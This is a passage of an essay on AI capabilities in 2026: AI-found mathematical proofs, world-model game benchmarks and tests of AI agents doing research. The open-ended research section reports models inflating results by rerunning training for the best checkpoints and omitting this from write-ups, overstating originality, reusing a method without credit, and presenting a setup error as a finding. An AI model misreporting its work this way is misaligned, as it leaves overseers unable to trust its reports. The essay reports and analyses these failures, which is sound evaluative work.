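This seems to favour the quality of the model over the amount of search. However, a reasoning model searches within its own chain of thought, so the lack of an outside search program doesn't mean there was no search. OpenAI also measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. This is the right kind of experiment, but it covered only one problem.

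An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted argues that the model combined existing ideas from several subfields without inventing a new technique. It says AI can draw on more past work than any person can, and more readily works through approaches that will probably fail. The first advantage comes mostly from pretraining, and the second is search.

### From $200 a proof to 10,000 agents

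In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the work of an early version of its GPT-6 Astra model. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems and failed, without spending much on any of them. Two models that were already public later proved one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in an ordinary chat window. Solving that problem therefore required someone to pick the right question and let the model work on it, not a better predictor.

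The Navier–Stokes problem took far more search. The question is whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down, and in September OpenAI's agents proved that they can. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took part and that the solution cost millions of dollars. According to OpenAI, people moved agents over from other problems and gave them a solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity. They encouraged groups of agents to pursue different approaches, then used the company's Codex tool to collect each group's best insights and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received some of these insights.

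The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison, the work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Those tokens would cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, more than 30,000 times the cost of the average result in August.

Search alone may not explain this result. OpenAI started the project because of a "step change in performance" in its internal model, and it switched the agents to a further trained version partway through. Nobody has reported what 10,000 copies of the older model would have found.

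### The October proofs

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. If so, the Ars Technica article's description of AI as recombining known techniques was out of date within months.

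OpenAI's unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions OpenAI named include a result on the Riemann zeta function, but the article doesn't list Unique Games among them. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model mostly got a single prompt, which told it to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

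OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. This average covers only the successes. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so if each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family. That is still a small amount of computing, but it is about ten times what the three-hour figure suggests, because much of the search went into finding which problems the model could solve.

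Less is known about how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on October 18. The 1991 conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), which paraphrases the company's statement in Chinese, identifies the key step as the construction of a new auxiliary equation. It gives the dates of the proof but no figures for agents, tokens or failed attempts. The new equation suggests that the models had good mathematical ideas, but they could also have found it after trying and abandoning thousands of others.

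### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. It gives the best possible limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof on November 20. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of Claude.

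*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He proposed combining two very different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the project to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In his example, one step needed a long chain of a particular construction, and Claude suggested a length that grows with the square root of the size of the problem. He said there were tens of such moments.

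A person therefore narrowed the search at the start, and the model supplied many of the ideas that made it work. Those ideas are more direct evidence about the model's quality than a count of agents would be. But the reports give no figures for computing power or failed approaches like those OpenAI gave for Navier–Stokes, so readers can't tell whether the model made a brilliant suggestion at once or after 500 bad ones.

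### What the proof checker did

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Many accounts mention Lean alongside these results, but only some systems find proofs by submitting attempts to Lean until one passes. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes one such system, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step. The system solved nine open Erdős problems.

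In most of the larger results, however, Lean was used only after the proof had been found. OpenAI's models found the August arguments first and then translated them into Lean. The translation took another 17 hours for Navier–Stokes and was finished the next day for local smoothing. People checked the unit distance proof, which was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

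Much of the evaluation during the search must therefore have come from the models themselves. Thezvi notes that their reasoning traces show them spending much of their effort on verification. Other designs spread this work among agents. For a different proof, of a 50-year-old conjecture, OpenAI published a prompt that told the model to delegate to up to 64 agents working in parallel. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* explains that communication among many agents is known to reduce false proofs and invented references.

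The October release gives a rough idea of how reliable this self-checking is. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. That is 17 out of 722, a low rate for unrefereed mathematics, though one day is too short to find subtle mistakes. At least in mathematics, these models can evaluate long arguments quite well without a formal checker.

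Lean mattered much more for the Riemann hypothesis, where the Lean code was the publication. It had 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than a person could read. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. They checked that the theorem matched the original hypothesis and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions.

Checkers may also have helped train these models by rewarding correct proofs, as DeepSeek's program rewarded correct answers. This may have been the most important use of a checker, but OpenAI's announcements of the unit distance and October results don't describe the training.

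### Changing the model and the budget separately

The laboratories' own results combine better models with more search, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI, a research group, came closer to separating the two effects. It asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 important unsolved Erdős problems and gave five models one attempt at each. Each attempt had a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and a solution counted only if it passed a Lean-based checker.

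GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none with the same budget and checker, so a better model made a difference here. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets, varying the setup and the number of attempts. The table includes all of Astra's attempts:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
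| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | |

Spending rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five. Every solution to the three newly solved problems cost more than $300. These problems seem to have needed longer attempts, and repeating the original ones might not have solved them. A few more attempts at this level of spending didn't solve any of the other 63 problems. Astra solved two problems every time and never solved most of the others, so its attempts are far from independent draws with the same chance of success.

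Even this experiment can't show which component the failed attempts lacked. Epoch AI points out that putting a major result into Lean is almost a separate project. Astra may have found arguments for some of the 63 problems but run out of money while formalising them, in which case the checker was the obstacle.

A better model is also not necessarily a better predictor. Companies improve their models through pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Astra may have gained from both. OpenAI's results on First Proof, a set of ten research problems, are ambiguous in the same way. *Our First Proof submissions* reports that OpenAI's model solved more of the problems as training went on, and that people chose some of the submitted answers from several attempts.

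### Did pretraining have to come first?

Defenders of prediction can instead credit these results to better pretraining. Reinforcement learning and search are old methods, and neither could make a language model prove theorems until pretraining was good enough.

The training method supports them. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight solutions will contain no right answer 92% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, the model will almost never produce a right answer. It can't learn from its rewards until pretraining has made right answers likely enough to appear among the solutions it tries. DeepSeek's developers ran into this limit. They reported that the same training produced no meaningful gains on AIME in two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters.

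*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested the relationship on artificial problems, where the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard but not out of reach. The models could transfer a skill to a new kind of setting if pretraining had included a small amount of that setting, but not if it had included almost none. This explains much of the dispute over Yue's result, because whether reinforcement learning adds ability depends on what the predictor can nearly do already.

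The unit distance proof fits this account. It uses specialised results about number fields that algebraic number theorists knew well but had never connected with this problem. A model trained without any of their work would have had to develop a branch of mathematics itself before attempting the proof.

However, this argument shows only that good pretraining was necessary. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME after pretraining, and reaching 77.9% required no more pretraining. The bottleneck probably moved. For earlier and smaller models it was prediction, because their searches contained nothing worth selecting. By 2024 it was the ability to search through what the best models knew and recognise what worked. For the models of late 2026, the evidence is too mixed to identify a single bottleneck, because companies have improved pretraining and reinforcement learning and increased the amount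 of search at the same time.

### Checkable tasks as a new streetlamp

Critics of prediction say that researchers chose it because text already contains the right answer to every prediction. A proof checker or a test suite does almost the same for reinforcement learning, since it grades millions of attempts without human help and makes progress easy to measure. The streetlamp critique may therefore apply to mathematics and programming too, and the proofs of 2026 may be little evidence of what AI can do in fields where answers are harder to check.

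DeepSeek's work contains an early example. R1-Zero got its answers right, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, because its rewards covered only the answer and its format. To fix this, the developers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and, in a last stage, rewards from neural networks trained to predict what people prefer. According to the survey, they added these rewards only after training on fixed rules had made the model's reasoning solid. Learned rewards are easier to exploit than a rule that compares two numbers.

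The Riemann proof has a similar weakness on a much larger scale. Lean could certify that the proof was right, but not that it explained anything. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and no program can yet score an explanation. Alpöge admitted that he did not understand all of the proof, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. The code was also far longer than necessary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the 17 million lines to 300,000, and to 76,000 with extreme compression.

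Lean also can't be used to judge whether a question was worth asking. People chose the 4,000 problems behind the October release, and earlier mathematicians had decided over decades that those problems mattered. A Defector article raises the concern that AI will use up the supply of good conjectures, because mathematicians develop the taste to form new ones by struggling with old ones.

Terence Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed this limit in March 2026. According to OpenAI's summary (OpenAI, 2026), they thought AI could help with less-studied problems, "especially when verification is strong", but that research at the frontier still depended on human creativity and choice of goals. Their view of less-studied problems held up well, but their view of frontier research soon became outdated, as AI solved several of the most prominent open problems over the following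 eight months.

The central disagreement about the Riemann proof is how far these abilities extend beyond mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the proof's methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that they hardly generalise beyond mathematics and code, so that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are more compatible than they sound, because a company can test whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but nobody can rerun a wedding repeatedly and score the results.

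The streetlamp critique is also weaker here. The unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model, and many of the October proofs were ordinary written arguments that no program had checked. These models had learned to judge informal reasoning, which takes them somewhat beyond problems with automatic checks. But mathematicians agree unusually well on whether an argument is correct, even when it is informal, and a model can test each step of a proof within its chain of thought.

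Physics lacks this advantage. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying and failing to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failed attempt is weak evidence, and the Navier–Stokes agents used over 300 times as many tokens. But even a consistent theory would have needed an experiment, not just a longer search, to show that it describes our universe.

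## Games without instructions: tests that separate modelling from planning

A physicist with a theory of quantum gravity would have to choose an experiment, run it, and revise the theory if the result contradicted it. Researchers test AI systems on a small version of this work, using games that come without instructions. The player has to find out how the game behaves and then use what it has learned. It has to choose its own experiments, unlike the network that learned Manhattan's streets, which was given its routes. It also has to learn from a few experiments, whereas MuZero learned its models from an enormous number of games.

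### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known of these tests is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, founded the foundation with Mike Knoop. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public. On each turn, the player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol and has to change it to match a target before running out of energy.

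The player has to explore by searching for actions that reveal something about the game. It uses the results to build a model that predicts what each action will do. It also has to infer the goal, because it can't evaluate any position without one, and then plan a route to that goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what it learned in the earlier ones.

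The score for a level compares the number of actions *a* that the AI took with the number *h* in a human baseline:

$$\text{score}=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. Thinking does not lower the score. To set the baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public, ten per game, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it.

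The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. In a six-level game, the first level is worth about 5% of that game's score, so a model would score roughly 0.5% overall by matching people on the first level of one game in ten and completing nothing else.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The official test provides no outside tools, such as a program for running code. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% this way in late July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

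Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the test setup had held its models back. One setting preserved the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair.

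The same change raised GPT-6 Astra's best score in September from 62.7% in the standard setup to 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With those features, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's result also relied on the provider's memory features.

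Astra's scores suggest that by September its main obstacle in the standard setup was memory. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% at the highest setting without them. The world model depends on memory here, although memory is not one of the three components. A language model's weights don't change during a game, so whatever the model learns about the rules exists only in its notes and earlier reasoning.

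### AutumnBench

ARC-AGI-3 gives one score for everything a player does. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tried to test modelling and planning separately. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of board games. The player first explores a world without any goal, for as long as it likes, and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tasks:

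- **Hidden parts:** it watches a recording in which part of the grid is masked, and picks the correct contents from six options.
- **Changed rule:** it plays a version in which one rule changes at some point, and has to say when.
- **Planning:** it has to bring part of the grid into a stated arrangement, without resets.

Warrier and colleagues gave the resulting 129 problems to 517 people and five models, and later to Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the models' scores as percentages, with the results of acting at random where these are comparable.

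| Player | Hidden parts | Changed rule | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| Random actions | 16.7 | – | 39.9 |

As the last row shows, pressing keys at random for up to 1,000 steps reaches the goal in about 40% of the planning problems, more often than any of the five original models did. This undermines the apparent finding that most of the models are better at planning than at prediction. The models also explored from scratch for each problem, so a model that predicted well and planned badly in one world might have explored less for the planning problem.

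People scored 90.2% overall on AutumnBench, against 39.9% for Opus 4.6. This exaggerates the gap, because the human figure is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem. A planning problem counts as solved if five of the 20 people solved it. Opus 4.6 also scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so the models of late 2026 would probably do much better on AutumnBench too.

### A cell that moves by itself

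Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on one AutumnBench world show how modelling can go wrong. The world is a black grid with one blue cell near the middle. When Claude pressed the right arrow, the cell moved left, and Claude wrote that the controls were reversed. The cell also moved left when Claude pressed the up and down arrows, and Claude added this to its list of rules. At the left edge, the cell jumped back and forth between two positions whatever Claude pressed, and Claude wrote that it was trapped.

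The notes don't record Claude trying either of the two most useful experiments, which were resetting to put the cell back in the middle and waiting to see whether it moved when nobody pressed anything.

Claude then took the test, a recording in which the cell moved although the player was doing nothing. It first called this gravity, then an oscillation, then a steady climb. Warrier and colleagues classify this world as random and as one that changes by itself, so the cell was probably moving at random, a possibility Claude never considered. It eventually picked the option whose blue cells best matched the places where the recorded player had clicked, although the cells had kept moving since.

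### Experiments, models, goals and plans

This episode combines too little experimentation with a bad world model, and other evidence helps to separate the two. In AutumnBench, resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions. Together they made up less than 7% for each of the original models, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people also tended to repeat their earlier actions with small changes, as an experimenter does to isolate a cause.

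But more experiments would not have been enough, because Claude 4 Sonnet failed to work out the rules it had already observed. While exploring, it triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules at least once, compared with 92.5% for people, and still got only about a quarter of the available points.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found the same weakness in 160 replays from models that scored below 1%. The most common failure was to notice what an action did without fitting it into a model of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined them to copy the target picture. In another, it won the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did. The win made it more confident in that theory, which ruined its attempt at the second level.

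Some failures came from misunderstanding the goal instead. In the game CN04, Opus 4.7 discovered how to rotate and place the pieces but tried to lay whole shapes on top of each other, when the goal is to join the pieces' connectors without any overlap. A perfect model of how the pieces move would not have corrected this, because Opus was evaluating positions against the wrong goal.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, came closest to measuring these failures one at a time. Their system makes a language model write its theory of a game as a program. It then checks the program against every move so far, searches within the program for a plan, and compares the program's prediction with the result of each action, stopping the plan at the first mismatch. They removed these parts in turn and had Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten public ARC-AGI-3 games that take people the most actions:

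| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| Theory written in prose, not as a program | 58.8% |
| No check against earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No planning tool | 59.2% |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from letting the model continue a plan after one of its predictions had failed. On one level of LS20, the model assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. Its prediction failed, but it followed the same plan for another 42 actions, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. In the version without a check to stop this, 58% of all actions across the ten games came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed.

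Another level of LS20 is a clear example of bad planning despite accurate predictions. In the run without the planning tool, the model's program had correctly predicted all 252 moves before the level began. The model then worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system. If people also needed 65, the slower run would score only 8% on that level.

These results measure how much each tool helps, which is slightly different from how bad the model is at each task, because a model without a planning tool can still plan on its own. The losses also add up to 59 points, nearly the whole score, so they must overlap.

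### What remains when the rules are known

A more direct test is to give a model the correct rules and see whether it still fails. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026) did this with 70 games made of short strings of text, in which the player normally has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, voles run away from beetles, and in another, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without help. It won 69 when given a short description of the rules, with no advice on strategy.

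This is the strongest evidence so far that a missing world model held AI back. Gemini could already plan well enough to win almost every game and lacked only knowledge of how the games worked. However, the description included the winning condition, so part of the improvement may come from knowing the goal. Battleday and colleagues also designed the games to be hard to figure out. The same experiment would show no improvement in chess, where every player starts with the rules.

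Passive prediction is only part of discovering a game's rules. The player also has to search for informative experiments and judge which theories survive them, so prediction, search and evaluation all contribute to its world model.

AutumnBench offers a partial counterexample. Warrier and colleagues built a program with access to the true rules of every world, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three tasks. They take this as a sign that AI needs better inference under uncertainty and better long-term planning. On planning problems, though, the program considered at most ten options per step, while a 16×16 grid allows 256 different clicks, and it looked no more than ten steps ahead. Its failures show that a perfect model helps little when the planner is weak, which is the reverse of Gemini's situation.

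### Whose idea of intelligence?

In 2019, Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of by its performance on particular tasks. ARC-AGI-3 scores systems on this efficiency. Chollet also believes a general system shouldn't need human guidance designed for the task. In early tests, researchers at Duke University built software around Opus 4.6 that raised its score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another.

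A benchmark like this reflects its designers' idea of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it an "opinionated decision" to measure efficiency only in actions. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted and $5 more per game finished. A score based on cost would have favoured people. Battleday and colleagues decided not to score efficiency, because a good experiment may lead away from the goal. The baseline was also a choice. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave it at launch as the second-best of ten players, but by April it was the median.

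The choice of games also favours people. Chollet's team built them around ideas that people acquire early, such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity, and sent back any game that too few testers could finish. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore partly a result of this screening. It means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all.

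Battleday and colleagues object that ARC-AGI-3 mixes discovery with visual perception. They translated five of its games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. The foundation had argued that perception wasn't the obstacle, because the Duke software succeeded with the same grids. But that software let the model process the grids with code, which may have removed the perceptual difficulty.

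Companies could also have trained their models on many similar games. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Astra's results on DiG-bench make it less likely that such training explains the whole improvement. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games without their system, and these games came out only weeks before Astra.

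Before the launch, Chollet's foundation expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. Astra proved this wrong within six months. The foundation still doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, and had said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of one. It points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a player that finds the right rule can rely on it, and it is clear when a player has won.

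## Open-ended research: work that no program can check

Open-ended research rarely ends in clear success or failure. A researcher has to decide which question to ask, what evidence would answer it, when to abandon an approach and whether the result was worth having, and no program can check those decisions. People in the field call the ability to make them well "research taste" or judgement. If AI mainly lacks the ability to evaluate, it should do especially badly at this kind of research.

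Most of the recent tests concern research on AI itself. Companies want to automate this research, and its experiments run on computers, so an AI agent doesn't have to wait for a laboratory.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, the group that tested models on Erdős problems, asked whether a model could invent a technique as good as one that people had recently published. It chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary training on checkable answers gives a model only one number per attempt, so a long program that crashes simply scores zero. SDPO also uses the error message. The model reprocesses its failed attempt together with the message and gives every token a new probability. If the program crashed because it divided by the length of an empty list, the division should become less likely. Training then moves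 the model's original predictions towards the revised ones.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen SDPO or had internet access. They had to think of a method, program it, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. In a longer report with the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is practically no improvement.

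Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average, even if the method adds nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were.

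These models pursued a high score instead of a good method even though they could tell that the reruns were misleading, so this was not simply a failure of evaluation. Owen and Bye say it is unclear to what extent this was cheating, confusion or incoherence.

A program could score the main result in this test, unlike in most open-ended research, so the lack of a checker can't explain why the models found so little. Knowing the answer didn't fully solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

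The comparison sets a high bar for the models, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, and many human teams with the same budget would probably have found nothing as good. It also covers only one task. The misleading write-ups are more worrying than the low scores, because a person has to check everything reported by a model that produces them.

### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without an automatic score. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect failures in a certain kind of neural network. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for graphics chips and full web access. The researchers who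 wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, set up their machines and run hundreds of experiments without help. They had also proposed directions much like those the original authors took. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them handmade or artificial, and dropped them when the results were poor. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

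Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats to their findings. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, and one declared its project complete seven hours early.

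The two graders were co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own answers to the questions. Still, their complaints about weak data and unsupported conclusions are specific, and AI reviewers made many of the same ones.

According to a Nature Portfolio article reposted as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), some outside experts thought that a stricter set of tools and controls around the model would fix part of the problem. This is plausible, since two settings greatly improved OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, nearly all the same failures appeared. This makes it less likely that one particular setup caused the failures, though a better setup might still prevent some of them.

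### A research group's own work

Epoch AI also tried to automate its own work. Its October study tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Even with these models, someone had to find and fix the mistakes in every task.

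The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that involved judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models. None met Epoch AI's standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

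GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The index evidently doesn't measure something that matters in this kind of work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers one explanation in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, where he describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, and good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits a model that does well on tests and worse when people grade its work by hand.

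### Search, evaluation or prediction?

Most of these failures have a natural place among the three components, but nearly all of them could also belong somewhere else:

| Failure | Most natural place | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing existing methods | Search | Prediction: the model proposes whatever is common in its training text |
| Relying on first attempts | Search | Evaluation: the model thought the first attempt was good enough |
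| Staying with a failing approach | Search | Evaluation: the model underestimated how badly it was failing |
| Dropping good ideas after poor tests | Evaluation | Prediction: the model didn't foresee that the data would be uninformative |
| Reporting a setup error as a finding | Evaluation | Prediction: the model misunderstood how the experiment worked |
| Missing the key findings | Evaluation | Prediction: the model didn't know what readers would find surprising |
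| Preferring its own work | Evaluation | Prediction: familiar wording may seem better to the model that produced it |
| Leaving half the budget unspent | Prediction | Evaluation: the model thought the work was finished |
| Ignoring instructions | None of the three | Memory: the instructions lost influence over a long project |

The shadowed papers show how these failures can combine. The agents searched well at first and found much the same directions as the human authors, but then discarded them because of bad experiments. When the reviewers criticised what was left, the agents didn't search for a better design. Accurate criticism wasn't enough at that point, because a reviewer can identify a weak experiment without knowing how to replace it.

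It isn't clear that more computing power would have helped, because the agents left so much of their budget unused. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck, and that one of the AI reviewing tools can't be trusted on its own. OpenAI did use thousands of agents productively on the Navier–Stokes problem, but people directed them.

A larger experiment gives a different picture of the agents' weaknesses. According to ixbt.com's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. People set the broad directions and the budgets. Two AI judges, who weren't told which papers came from agents, compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints:

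| Criterion, out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Support for the conclusions | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The human graders in the shadow evaluations reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave the first agent 3 out of 4 for originality and 2 for quality, and the second agent 2 for originality and 1 for quality. The samples and systems differ, so the AI judges may be right about the larger collection. But models that prefer their own output to better human work are questionable judges of rigour. Their preference for human work on novelty and significance is more convincing, because it goes against that bias. The organisers also saw agents choose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and people had to sort through the results to find those that deserved attention.

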